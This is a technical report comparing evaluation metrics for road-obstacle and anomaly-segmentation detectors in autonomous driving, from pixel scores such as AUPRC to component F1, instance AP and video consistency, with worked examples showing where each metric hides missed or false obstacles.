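Reichard and colleagues scored the masks on ten validation images, using mean IoU over pixels. One version of Clipomaly has an AUPRC of 93.9% and a mean IoU of 76.2%, while Maskomaly has 93.4% and 67.5%. Mean IoU is a pixel score and does not count objects, but it still separates two detectors with nearly equal AUPRC.

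Omitting component scores also affects how later papers present earlier work. In 2026, Mu and colleagues compared LARAD with ten other detectors on SegmentMeIfYouCan and listed only AUPRC and FPR95. On the anomaly track, their table shows that OoDDINO has a better FPR95 than RbA, the detector it extends, but a lower AUPRC (85.6% against 90.9%). The table leaves out mean F1, which is 54.9% for OoDDINO and 46.8% for RbA.

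*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation*, also from 2026, reports AUPRC and FPR95 on the validation images of both tracks. Its method finds gaps in the predicted road surface and uses CLIP to check whether each gap contains a familiar object. It gives every pixel in the gap the same score, 0.99 if CLIP does not recognise the object and 0.05 if it does, so each decision adds or removes an entire component. On the obstacle track this raises Maskomaly's AUPRC from 88.5% to 93.2%, but the paper does not report how many more obstacles the method detected or how many false ones it removed.

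A reader also cannot estimate the missing values from AUPRC. On the obstacle track, LARAD's AUPRC of 90.6% falls between LR's 92.0% and PixOOD's 88.9%, but LR has a mean F1 of 78.4% and PixOOD has one of 50.8%.

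## Which scores register a missed or an invented obstacle?

AUPRC and FPR95 alone don't show how many obstacles a detector missed or invented. Component scores come closer because they count objects, but they also have gaps. How each error affects each score is easy to see on a constructed test set where the detector makes one error at a time.

### Four errors, one at a time

Suppose ten obstacles lie well apart on 15 million pixels of road. Five are large (9,600 pixels each) and five are small (400 pixels each). Together they cover 50,000 pixels, about 0.3% of the pool, as in RoadObstacle21. A perfect detector would have an AUROC, AUPRC and mean F1 of 100% and an FPR95 of 0%. The table shows the scores when an otherwise perfect detector makes one of these errors:

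- it misses one small obstacle completely
- it covers only half of one large obstacle
- it flags a block of 50 by 50 road pixels
- it flags the same number of road pixels, 2,500, as 100 separate specks of 5 by 5

The calculation assumes that missed pixels score like ordinary road and false pixels like ordinary obstacles.

| Error | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR95 | Missed obstacles | False components | Mean F1 |
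|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small obstacle missed | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 94.7% |
| Large obstacle half covered | 95.2% | 90.6% | 47.9% | 1 if τ is 0.5 or more | 0 | 97.1% |
| One false blob | 99.99% | 95.2% | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 95.2% |
| 100 false specks, no size filter | 99.99% | 95.2% | 0.02% | 0 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 100 false specks, 50-pixel filter | 99.99% | 95.2% | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

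Detecting only half of the large obstacle lowers AUPRC by 9.4 points, while missing the small one lowers it by 0.8. Mean F1 drops by 2.9 points for the first error and 5.3 for the second. The mean F1 ranking makes more sense for driving, because a car can brake for an obstacle it has partly detected but not for one it has missed.

The missed small obstacle does not change FPR95. The detector could miss all five small obstacles, half the obstacles in the set, and FPR95 would still be 0%, because together they make up only 4% of the obstacle pixels. Mean F1 would fall to 66.7%.

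FPR95 rises sharply once the missed share passes 5%. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020) encountered this when they introduced road inpainting in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*. Their detector searches only the area that a separate network recognises as road or sidewalk, and gives everything else a score of zero. They tested it on 275 images from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, counting only pixels on the true road. With the true road outline as input, AUPRC was 91.3% and FPR95 was 1.0%. With the outline predicted by the network, AUPRC fell to 84.8% and FPR95 rose to 99.1%.

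The network's outline left out part of the road, and the detector missed every obstacle there. In one image, the network classified an obstacle beside a vehicle's shadow as background. On the 100 validation images, switching to the network's outline raised FPR95 only from 2.2% to 3.1%, presumably because the missed obstacles made up less than 5% of the obstacle pixels.

The pixel scores in the table are the same whether the 2,500 falsely flagged pixels form one blob or 100 specks. Component scores differ between the two cases, but which one scores worse depends on whether the size filter is applied. Without the filter, the specks count as 100 invented obstacles and mean F1 drops to 16.7%. When the filter is applied, it removes the specks and the detector appears perfect.

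Mean F1 is also nearly the same for one missed obstacle and one invented obstacle (94.7% and 95.2%), so a reader needs the separate counts to know which occurred. For detectors that are far from perfect, the two errors no longer cost the same. If n is the number of true components, component F1 can be written as

F1 = 2·TP / (TP + n + FP)

Finding one more obstacle adds 2 to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, and each new false component adds 1 to the denominator. A detector can therefore add up to 2/F1 − 1 false components for every extra obstacle it finds without lowering its F1. On RoadObstacle21 at τ = 0.5, this limit is 2.6 false components for maximized entropy, about 31 for maximum softmax and about 79 for embedding density. The limit depends only on the detector's current F1, not on how dangerous a missed obstacle is compared with a needless stop.

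### Which obstacles detectors miss

Chan and colleagues divided the true components of each test set into eight groups by area, with 46 to 66 obstacles per group in RoadObstacle21 and 32 to 35 anomalies per group in RoadAnomaly21. Average sIoU tended to rise with component size.

They then set τ to 0, so that an object counts as missed only if the mask contains none of its pixels. Detectors missed fewer of the larger objects but a conspicuous number of the small ones. Poor outlines can't explain these misses, because one correct pixel would have been enough to count as a detection.

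We can roughly estimate how often this happens from the published totals. Of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, maximized entropy has an sIoU above 0.75 on 141, between 0.5 and 0.75 on 70, between 0.25 and 0.5 on 41, and 0.25 or less on the other 136. If the obstacles in each of the top three bands average the midpoint of their band, their sIoU values add up to 182.5. The detector's average sIoU of 47.9% over all obstacles implies a total of about 186, which leaves only about 3 for the other 136 obstacles, an average sIoU of 0.025.

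The estimate is sensitive to the best-covered obstacles. If they averaged 0.80 instead of 0.875, the other 136 would average 0.10. Either way, the detector probably missed many of those 136 completely or almost completely.

Detection was even worse on the LiDAR guided Small Obstacle dataset, where the average obstacle covers only 0.03% of the image. SynBoost, which Chan and colleagues call the best performer there, missed more than 1,000 of the 1,203 obstacles even at τ = 0.25. Many of the images are also dark or blurry, which makes detection harder.

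A benchmark can also remove small obstacles from the ground truth before it computes any score, and then neither pixel scores nor component scores can register a miss on them. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* drops obstacles under 225 pixels from LostAndFound and SOS, and under 100 pixels from LidarSOD. According to the paper, very small obstacles are frequent in all its datasets.

A pooled pixel score can also hide poor results on one category of objects. On RoadAnomaly21, maximized entropy has an AUPRC of 85.5%. When Chan and colleagues split the images by content, its AUPRC was 92.2% on the 59 images with only animals, 79.0% on the 23 with only vehicles, such as rickshaws and jet skis, and 51.6% on the 11 with other anomalies, such as cones and tents. The overall figure is close to the result for animals because animals dominate the set.

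Component scores put the two weaker categories in a different order. Mean F1 is 41.9% for animals, 16.2% for vehicles and 25.4% for the other anomalies. (These values seem to follow the older false-alarm rule, so they are comparable only with one another.)

### Missed or badly outlined?

Most published counts of missed obstacles use a τ well above 0, so they include both obstacles that the detector overlooked and obstacles it outlined badly. Comparing the counts at a low and a high τ helps separate the two. The table gives the results for RoadObstacle21, which has 388 obstacles.

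| Detector | Missed, τ = 0.25 | Missed, τ = 0.75 | False components, τ = 0.25 | False components, τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 136 | 247 | 151 | 174 |
| SynBoost | 133 | 286 | 352 | 414 |
| Road inpainting | 79 | 240 | 580 | 611 |
| Maximum softmax | 255 | 372 | 1,494 | 1,517 |
| Embedding density | 145 | 370 | 10,972 | 11,191 |

For maximized entropy, raising τ from 0.25 to 0.75 adds 111 missed obstacles, almost half of the 247 counted at τ = 0.75. All 111 have an sIoU above 0.25, so the detector responded to them but outlined them poorly, and a car might well have braked.

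The number of false components hardly changes with τ. Maximized entropy has 174 at τ = 0.75, and 151 of them are already false at τ = 0.25, which means that at least three quarters of each one's area lies on the road. Since only 23 predictions have a PPV between 0.25 and 0.75, most of the 151 probably touch no obstacle at all. For each of the other detectors, at least 85% of the components that are false at τ = 0.75 are also false at τ = 0.25.

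False-alarm counts under the PPV rule are easier to interpret than miss counts. A component counted as false is usually an invented obstacle, whatever the value of τ, but one counted as missed may be an obstacle that the detector did mark.

The choice of τ also changes which detector seems to miss fewer obstacles. At τ = 0.25, SynBoost misses 133 and maximized entropy misses 136, but at τ = 0.75, SynBoost misses 39 more than maximized entropy. Road inpainting misses 57 fewer obstacles than maximized entropy at τ = 0.25, but only 7 fewer at τ = 0.75. Mean F1 averages over this range of thresholds, so it partly measures how accurately a detector outlines obstacles.

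Embedding density is the extreme case, with misses rising from 145 at τ = 0.25 to 370 at τ = 0.75. It computes scores on a grid coarser than the image and interpolates them to full resolution, which probably blurs the obstacles' outlines.

### The same margin around a near and a distant box

Component scores count each object once, but they still put small obstacles at a disadvantage because blurred outlines lower their scores most. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle of 20 by 20 pixels but draws its outline 10 pixels too far out on every side. The prediction measures 40 by 40 pixels, so sIoU and PPV are both 400/1,600, or 0.25. Neither exceeds even the lowest threshold τ, which is 0.25, so the obstacle counts as missed and the prediction as false at all eleven thresholds.

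With the same margin, an obstacle of 200 by 200 pixels has an sIoU and PPV of 40,000/48,400, or 0.83, so it counts as found at every threshold, with no false alarm.

These could be the same box at two distances. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, recorded the LostAndFound images with a focal length of 2,300 pixels, so an object's width in the image is 2,300 pixels times its real width divided by its distance. A box 30 cm wide spans 20 pixels at about 35 metres and 200 pixels at 3.5 metres. (At the same focal length, the 225-pixel limit in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* removes a 30 cm cube once it is more than 46 metres away.)

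For a square obstacle with sides of s pixels and a margin of m pixels,

sIoU = PPV = (s / (s + 2m))²

With a margin of 10 pixels on each side, the box counts as found at τ = 0.5 only if it is at least 49 pixels wide, or within about 14 metres. At τ = 0.75, it must be at least 130 pixels wide, or within about 5 metres. At 35 metres the box therefore counts as missed, even though the detector marked every pixel of it and the margin is only 15 cm on each side. A car would lose little by steering around the larger outline.

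Pixel scores have the opposite bias. The margin adds 1,200 false pixels around the distant box and seven times as many, 8,400, around the near one, even though the near box's outline passes every component test.

Detectors that work in patches have difficulty avoiding such margins. Suppose a detector uses 14-by-14-pixel patches and flags each patch that contains any part of a 20-by-20-pixel obstacle. The prediction covers between 28 by 28 and 42 by 42 pixels, depending on where the obstacle falls on the grid, and sIoU ranges from 0.51 for the smallest prediction to 0.23 for the largest. The same obstacle can therefore pass at τ = 0.5 in one frame and fail at every τ in the next.

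Coarse patches may lower pixel scores too. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD with the image encoder DINOv2, which uses 14-pixel patches, and with the newer DINOv3, which uses 16-pixel patches. On the road region of LostAndFound, AUPRC was 87.46% with DINOv2 and 78.86% with DINOv3. They think the larger patches probably caused the drop.

Setting τ to 0 would remove the bias against small outlines, since any overlap would count as a detection. But it would be too lenient in other cases, counting a lorry as found if one pixel on its edge were flagged, or an obstacle as found if a stray speck happened to touch it.

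### When sIoU or PPV misleads alone

Average sIoU and average PPV each cover only one kind of error. False components on empty road do not affect sIoU, so a detector can produce many of them and still rank well on it. On RoadObstacle21, embedding density has an average sIoU of 35.6%, the fourth-best of the eleven detectors and well ahead of ODIN in fifth place with 20.7%. But at τ = 0.5 it also has 11,037 false components, about 34 per image, and an average PPV of 2.9%.

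PPV can be just as misleading, because an obstacle without any prediction on it adds nothing to the PPV average. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, maximum softmax nearly matches maximized entropy on average PPV (62.2% against 63.1%), but at τ = 0.5 it misses 1,575 of the 1,709 obstacles (92%), while maximized entropy misses 781.

Counting false alarms alone has the same weakness. The void classifier, which treats the unlabelled areas of Cityscapes as examples of anomalies, produces 108 false components on LostAndFound-NoKnown at τ = 0.5, the fewest of the eleven detectors, but it finds 11 obstacles and misses 1,698.

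In a more recent case, Sodano and colleagues tested ContMAV and its successor, Con2MAV, on their PANIC dataset, which has 800 street images from Bonn with more than 50 kinds of unfamiliar objects.

| Score on PANIC | ContMAV | Con2MAV |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| FPR95 | 66.4% | 35.3% |
| Average sIoU | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Average PPV | 72.1% | 64.7% |
| Mean F1 | 24.2% | 31.2% |

ContMAV has the better PPV, but Con2MAV is better on the other four scores. Sodano and colleagues explain that both detectors are cautious, so they make confident predictions with few false alarms but miss some unknown objects.

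"Some" understates how many anomalies the models miss. Con2MAV's average sIoU is 20.9%, so at most 42% of the anomalies can have an sIoU above 0.5, because a larger share would by itself push the average higher. Con2MAV therefore misses at least 58% of the anomalies at τ = 0.5, and ContMAV at least 70%. The AUPRC values above 90% do not reflect these misses, probably because a few large anomalies supply most of the pixels.

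### False alarms beside the road

Neither pixel-level nor object-level metrics register errors in areas that the benchmark excludes. On the obstacle track, a detector can flag every tree and building beside the road without affecting any score.

Lis and colleagues defend road-only scoring on the grounds that a self-driving car finds the road before it plans a path and will not leave it. They apply the same argument to the obstacles their own detector missed, reasoning that the car would drive only where the network had recognised road, so an obstacle outside that area posed no risk of collision. This holds for stationary objects if the planner always keeps the car inside that area, but an animal beside the road can walk onto it.

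The argument also relies on an accurate road outline. The benchmarks take theirs from human labels, but a car usually has to get it from another network, as Shoeb and colleagues point out in their survey. If that network labels a grass verge as road, the detector will run on an area that the benchmark never scored.

Road-only scoring can hide a detector's failures elsewhere in the image. When de Martino and colleagues scored the full frame of LostAndFound, the AUPRC of PixOOD with DINOv2 fell to 0.20%. The version with DINOv3 fell almost as far, to 0.31%, and its FPR95 rose from 14.61% to 62.11%. The DINOv2 version is better on both metrics when only the road is scored but worse on both over the full frame, where neither version would be usable.

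These full-frame figures are probably somewhat too harsh. De Martino and colleagues believed that LostAndFound labels every object in the frame, but Pinggera and colleagues, who created the dataset, describe labels only for the free road and the obstacles on it.

Full-frame scores can be higher. On OSDaR-AR, a set of 1,800 railway images with artificial obstacles, versions of PixOOD trained on railway scenes had an AUPRC of 43.62% with DINOv2 and 56.75% with DINOv3 at the highest resolution tested. FPR95 was about 30% for both, still far too many false-positive pixels for practical use.

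The anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan does score most of the area beside the road, since only 4% of its pixels are void. At τ = 0.5, maximized entropy has 421 false components on the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21, or 4.2 per image, compared with 0.5 per image on RoadObstacle21, even though the anomaly track has the stricter size filter. Some of the difference probably comes from the greater variety of the web photographs rather than the wider scoring area.

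### Roads without obstacles

Most stretches of an ordinary drive contain no obstacle, but the test sets have few such images, if any:

- RoadAnomaly21 has none. Chan and colleagues state that each image contains at least one anomaly.
- RoadObstacle21 probably has none. Chan and colleagues do not say so explicitly, but they photographed obstacles that they had placed on the road, at one distance per image.
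- LostAndFound-NoKnown may have some. According to *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), the subset it takes from LostAndFound leaves out images without objects, which implies that the original dataset had some. Chan and colleagues do not mention removing empty roads when they describe their own filtering.
- PANIC has none, because Sodano and colleagues filtered out images without anomalies.

Adding images of empty road to a test set can add false alarms but not missed obstacles. Maximized entropy produces 158 false components on the 327 images of RoadObstacle21 at τ = 0.5. If it produced as many per image on empty roads, adding 327 such images would lower its F1 from 55.7% to 46.1%, and adding 3,270 would lower it to 18.1%. Average sIoU and the number of missed obstacles would stay the same. AUPRC would fall, while AUROC and FPR95 would barely change if the added road resembled the road already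 in the set.

In normal driving the imbalance is far greater. If one frame in 1,000 showed an obstacle scene like those in RoadObstacle21 and the rates stayed the same, maximized entropy would produce about 750 false components for every obstacle it found. Many would be the same crack or shadow detected in successive frames, so a car would have fewer separate false alarms than this figure suggests. Still, an F1 of 55.7% is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect on an ordinary trip.

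The false-alarm rate could also be higher in bad weather. When Chan and colleagues scored their extra night and snowstorm images separately, maximized entropy had an AUPRC of 41.0% at night and 30.5% in snowstorms, against 85.1% on the main set.

Lis and colleagues found a steeper drop on 55 frames they recorded during snowfall, where snowflakes can trigger false alarms and droplets on the lens can hide parts of the scene. One earlier detector had learned from street scenes with photographs of unrelated objects pasted in. Its AUPRC fell from 70.8% in daylight to 0.7% in snow. The AUPRC of road inpainting, run with the predicted road outline, fell from 84.7% to 55.3%.

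## What other object-level scores exist, and what do they correct?

Component F1 can count a distant box as missed even when a detector marks every pixel of it, because the predicted outline is slightly too wide. An older score for road obstacles avoids this by requiring much less overlap.

### One correct strip is enough

Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars*, represent obstacles as stixels, narrow vertical strips with a known distance from the car. They score the strips by three rules:

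- a stixel is correct if more than half of it overlaps a labelled obstacle
- a stixel is false if more than half of it lies on free road, ignoring the 10 pixels around each real obstacle
- an obstacle counts as detected if it has at least one correct stixel

Suppose a detector finds a box of 20 by 20 pixels but draws the outline 9 pixels too far out on every side. The sIoU is (20/38)², or 0.28, so the box counts as missed at ten of the eleven overlap thresholds. A stixel through the middle of the same prediction is 38 pixels tall, and 20 of those pixels (53%) lie on the box, so the box counts as detected. The strips on either side don't count as false detections because they fall within the ignored margin.

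The margin corresponds to about 22 cm at a distance of 50 metres. A false alarm that close to a real obstacle hardly changes what the car has to do, but ignoring such false alarms changes the score a lot. A stereo-camera detector called FPHT had about 5 false positives per frame in an earlier evaluation, but only about 0.5 when Ramos and colleagues ignored those next to real obstacles.

Under this lenient rule, the detection rate does not measure how much of an obstacle the detector found. For example, a correctly predicted strip 5 pixels wide may cover only 2.5% of a 200-by-200-pixel obstacle, which gives an sIoU of 0.025, but the obstacle still counts as detected. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is optimistic and treat the result as an approximate upper bound.

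They report misses and false alarms separately on LostAndFound. The network in the table labels obstacles in a single camera image.

| Detector | Obstacles detected | False stixels per frame | Frames with a false stixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo baseline | 17.7% | 41.6 | 60.0% |
| FPHT | 55.4% | 0.57 | 28.0% |
| Network | 73.8% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| Both FPHT and network agree | 42.1% | 0.009 | 0.3% |
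| Either FPHT or network | 84.1% | 0.67 | 30.4% |
| Probabilistic combination | 82.8% | 0.50 | 24.4% |

A wide false obstacle produces several false stixels, so the last column is a useful check. The stereo baseline averages about 69 false stixels per affected frame, mostly because it misjudges the shape of the road.

Ramos and colleagues also measured the distance to each labelled obstacle and found that the probabilistic combination detects more than 90% of obstacles up to 50 metres away. On the road, it produced one false positive every 2 km. Its rate on LostAndFound was much higher, at one every two frames, because the dataset concentrates on rare difficulties such as drawings on the road surface.

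### Matching each prediction to one object

The stixel rule is more lenient than sIoU, while instance average precision (instance AP) is stricter. Nekrasov and colleagues use it in OoDIS, their benchmark with separate labels for every object in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21. A detector has to return one mask per object, each with a confidence value. For a given IoU threshold t, the calculation works as follows:

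1. Sort the predictions by confidence, highest first.
2. Match each prediction to an object if their IoU reaches t and no earlier prediction has already matched that object. Count every other prediction as false.
3. Compute precision and recall after each prediction and take the area under the resulting curve, AP(t).

Instance AP is the average over ten thresholds:

AP = (AP(0.50) + AP(0.55) + … + AP(0.95)) / 10

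AP50 is the value at the first threshold alone.

Suppose an image set has four obstacles and a detector returns four predictions. Ranked from most to least confident, the first is correct, the second is false, the third is correct, and the fourth duplicates the first. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, and each match raises recall by a quarter. AP at this threshold is therefore (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 42%.

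Adding a hundred false predictions with lower confidence would leave the result at 42%, because recall would not rise any further. Nekrasov and colleagues therefore also report the number of predictions per frame, to show which detectors make too many.

In the version of OoDIS that scores bounding boxes, the detector UGainS makes 12.36 predictions per frame. The benchmark has 1,735 objects in 787 images, or 2.2 per image, so at least 82% of these predictions must be false or duplicates. However, Nekrasov and colleagues used low confidence cutoffs to obtain many predictions, and the cutoff in a car would be higher. The count also doesn't distinguish a prediction where there is no obstacle from a second mask on a real obstacle.

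Instance AP counts each object equally, but a margin of error that is the same in pixels still lowers a small object's IoU more than a large one's, as it does with sIoU. Instance AP therefore doesn't fully avoid size bias, although Nekrasov and colleagues say it does. If the prediction extends one pixel too far on every side, a 20-by-20-pixel box passes only seven of the ten IoU thresholds, while a 200-by-200-pixel box passes all ten.

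### Results on OoDIS

UGainS uses points from RbA's anomaly map to prompt SAM for object masks. Mask2Anomaly forms its instances from connected components. U3HS and the detector in *Prior2Former* (2025) cluster pixels with similar features in uncertain regions, and neither trains on examples of unfamiliar objects. *SAFe*, from September 2026, replaces connected regions in its anomaly map with masks from SAM 3.

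| Detector | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 32.6% | 17.7% | 41.7% | 35.5% |
| UGainS | 27.14% | 11.42% | 27.22% | 25.19% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 11.73% | 4.78% | 17.23% | 13.73% |
| Prior2Former | 5.60% | 0.59% | 2.25% | 3.21% |
| U3HS | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.22% | 0.19% |

This report calculates the mean for SAFe by weighting each dataset by its number of images, as the benchmark does. RoadAnomaly21 contains 43% of the objects but gets only 13% of the weight, so the mean gives little weight to crowded scenes, where every detector does worst.

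A method can have a high pixel score but a low instance score. On the anomaly track, SAFe has an AUPRC of 95.9% but an instance AP of 17.7%. On the obstacle track, SAFe and RbA have similar AUPRCs (95.5% and 95.1%), but SAFe's instance AP is 14.5 points higher than that of UGainS, which uses RbA's anomaly map.

The mean also does not show that which method scores higher depends on object size. For objects under 1,000 pixels, UGainS has an instance AP of 8.5% and Mask2Anomaly 1.3%. For objects over 10,000 pixels, Mask2Anomaly scores higher, with 32.2% against 17.4% for UGainS.

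Box scores can differ greatly from mask scores for the same detector. On RoadObstacle21, UGainS has an AP of 27.2% for masks but 8.1% for boxes. A single stray pixel can stretch the box around a 20-by-20-pixel obstacle to 30 by 20. The box IoU then falls to 0.67, while the mask IoU is still 0.998.

The best box results come from *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026). Its method, SynOE-OD, paints synthetic objects into street photographs and trains an ordinary object detector to recognise them as an extra class. Its best box AP on RoadObstacle21 is 57.6%, which can be compared with UGainS's 8.1% but not with SAFe's 41.7%, which is a mask AP.

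Ilyas and colleagues also publish counts, which help show what AP leaves out. These are their results on RoadAnomaly21 for SynOE-OD and for a detector with only ordinary traffic classes. They treat any detection by the second detector as an anomaly.

| Detector | Found | Missed | False | Box AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classes only | 445 | 286 | 6,772 | 2.4% |
| SynOE-OD | 419 | 312 | 1,222 | 25.2% |

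SynOE-OD has ten times the AP but misses 26 more objects. Its AP is higher because it makes far fewer false predictions and probably ranks the correct ones higher. A reader who saw only the AP might wrongly conclude that it misses fewer animals.

### The same detector under three scores

On RoadObstacle21, Mask2Anomaly has an AUPRC of 93.2%, a mean component F1 of 68.2% and an instance AP of 17.2%. The instance AP comes from OoDIS, which uses a slightly different image set that includes the 85 night and extreme-weather images excluded from the other two scores.

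Stricter overlap thresholds explain part of the drop to 17.2%. Instance AP uses thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, while mean F1 uses thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. But AP50 is only 28.4%, so the very high thresholds can't account for most of the difference. Merged objects probably don't either, because most scenes on this track contain only one or two objects.

Small obstacles are a more likely cause. Across the three OoDIS datasets, Mask2Anomaly's instance AP is 1.3% for objects under 1,000 pixels and 30.3% for those between 1,000 and 10,000. The added night images and the confidence ranking may also lower the result. Mask2Anomaly applies a special filter when it forms instances, so the two object-level scores may be computed from different masks.

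Panoptic quality separates bad outlines from failed detections. It multiplies the average IoU of matched objects by an F1 score, where a match requires an IoU above 0.5. *Prior2Former* reports a LostAndFound test of a version of Mask2Anomaly trained without examples of unfamiliar objects. Its matches have an average IoU of 73.5%, but its F1 is 13.5%, which gives a panoptic quality of 9.9%. The objects it matches have fairly good outlines, so its low score comes mainly from missed objects and false predictions, though panoptic quality does not show which is more common.

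### Regions or individuals?

Nekrasov and colleagues reject sIoU because it groups anomalies together. According to the OoDIS website, a map of anomalous pixels gives too little information for planning or for tracking objects between frames.

When a dog stands in front of a pile of boxes, for example, the mask shows the two as one region, and sIoU gives full credit for it. If the dog walks away, part of the region moves and part stays, so a tracker that treats the region as one object can't assign it a sensible speed. Two correct instance masks would let the tracker follow the dog alone.

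However, instance AP can favour the detector that is worse for avoiding collisions. If a flock of 30 sheep forms one region, one detector might mark the entire flock as a single blob, while another outlines 15 sheep perfectly and misses the other 15. Instance AP is 0% for the first and 50% for the second, even though a car relying on the second mask could hit the 15 unmarked sheep. Component scoring counts the flock as found at all eleven thresholds for the first detector but at only five for the second.

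This example supports Chan and colleagues' decision to score regions because a car needs to know where the anomalies are. Sodano and colleagues and *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) criticize pixel scores for neglecting small anomalies. Counting either regions or individuals addresses this criticism, so it does not help decide between them.

The choice between counting connected components and counting individual objects matters most for groups of animals. Labelling individuals raised the number of objects in RoadAnomaly21 from 262 to 739 on the same 100 images, and some flocks contain several dozen sheep. The number in RoadObstacle21 rose from 388 to 557, but much of this increase probably comes from the 85 extra images. At the original rate of 1.19 components per image, 412 images would contain about 489 components, which leaves only about 68 objects added by separating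 regions. The two ways of counting therefore usually agree for lost cargo.

### Per-region overlap

Per-region overlap (PRO) keeps regions as the unit but does not require a minimum overlap. For n true components and a mask M(δ) at pixel threshold δ, it is

PRO(δ) = (1/n) · Σ |k ∩ M(δ)| / |k|

where the sum runs over all true components k. PRO is the pixel recall of each component, averaged with equal weight. In the earlier example with one large cow and ten small boxes, a detector that marks only the cow has a pixel recall of 96% but a PRO of 9%.

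PRO does not penalize false alarms, so flagging the whole image scores 100%. Researchers therefore often average PRO over thresholds up to a fixed false positive rate, commonly 30%. A 30% limit is still loose for roads, since on RoadObstacle21 it would allow about 117,000 false positive pixels per million image pixels, compared with 1,200 obstacle pixels.

*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) uses PRO to compare eight detectors, most of them developed for industrial inspection, on AnoVox, a set of 1,850 simulated road images. It defines PRO in words and doesn't state a limit on false positives. PRO hardly separates two of the detectors, CFA (0.94) and RD4AD (0.91), when they use the same feature extractor. RD4AD's anomaly map is much less precise, however, with an AUPRC of 0.16 compared with 0.68 for CFA.

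PRO also gives partial credit, so it does not show how many objects were missed. Covering half of each of two obstacles gives the same 50% as covering one completely and missing the other. Genilotti and colleagues found that their most accurate detector, Dinomaly, tends to miss very small or distant objects, yet its PRO is still at least 0.90.

About 85% of the AnoVox frames contain no anomaly, so Genilotti and colleagues can score whole frames as normal or anomalous. This measures false alarms in frames without anomalies, which isn't possible on the main SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets. But a detector can label a frame correctly without locating the anomaly correctly. PatchCore, another of the eight detectors, has a frame-level F1 of 0.97 but a PRO of 0.63 and an AUPRC of 0.09.

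### Consistency from frame to frame

All these scores treat frames separately, so they do not measure whether a detection flickers. For a run of T video frames, let Aᵢ be the true obstacle pixels in frame i and Âᵢ the predicted ones. Video consistency, as used in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, is

VC = |(Â₁ ∩ … ∩ Â_T) ∩ (A₁ ∩ … ∩ A_T)| / |A₁ ∩ … ∩ A_T|

The denominator counts the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame, and the numerator counts those that the detector also flags in every frame. If the detector misses an obstacle in even one frame, none of that obstacle's pixels count as consistent.

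A detector that flags everything has a perfect VC. The paper therefore introduces VC*, the harmonic mean of VC for obstacles and VC for the background:

VC* = 2 · VC_obstacle · VC_background / (VC_obstacle + VC_background)

Flagging everything now gives a score of zero, because every background pixel is misclassified. But a single false obstacle has almost no effect. In a LostAndFound frame of about 2.1 million pixels, one covering 2,500 pixels lowers background consistency by roughly 0.1 percentage points.

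The paper's results on LostAndFound show how far VC* can diverge from component F1. CC-SAM2 is its own video detector, built on SAM 2.

| Detector | Component F1 | VC* |
|---|---|---|
| EAM | 46.67% | 49.33% |
| Maximum softmax | 35.57% | 22.84% |
| CC-SAM2 | 14.70% | 54.15% |
| Void classifier | 0.05% | 23.34% |

The void classifier has a slightly higher VC* than maximum softmax, although its component F1 is almost zero. VC* pools pixels, so a few large obstacles that a detector marks consistently can outweigh many small ones it misses.

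Motion can also exclude small obstacles from the obstacle part of the score. As the car approaches, an obstacle shifts and grows in the image. If a small obstacle moves by more than its own width over the T frames, no pixel belongs to it in every frame. The detector could then miss it in all T frames without lowering VC*.
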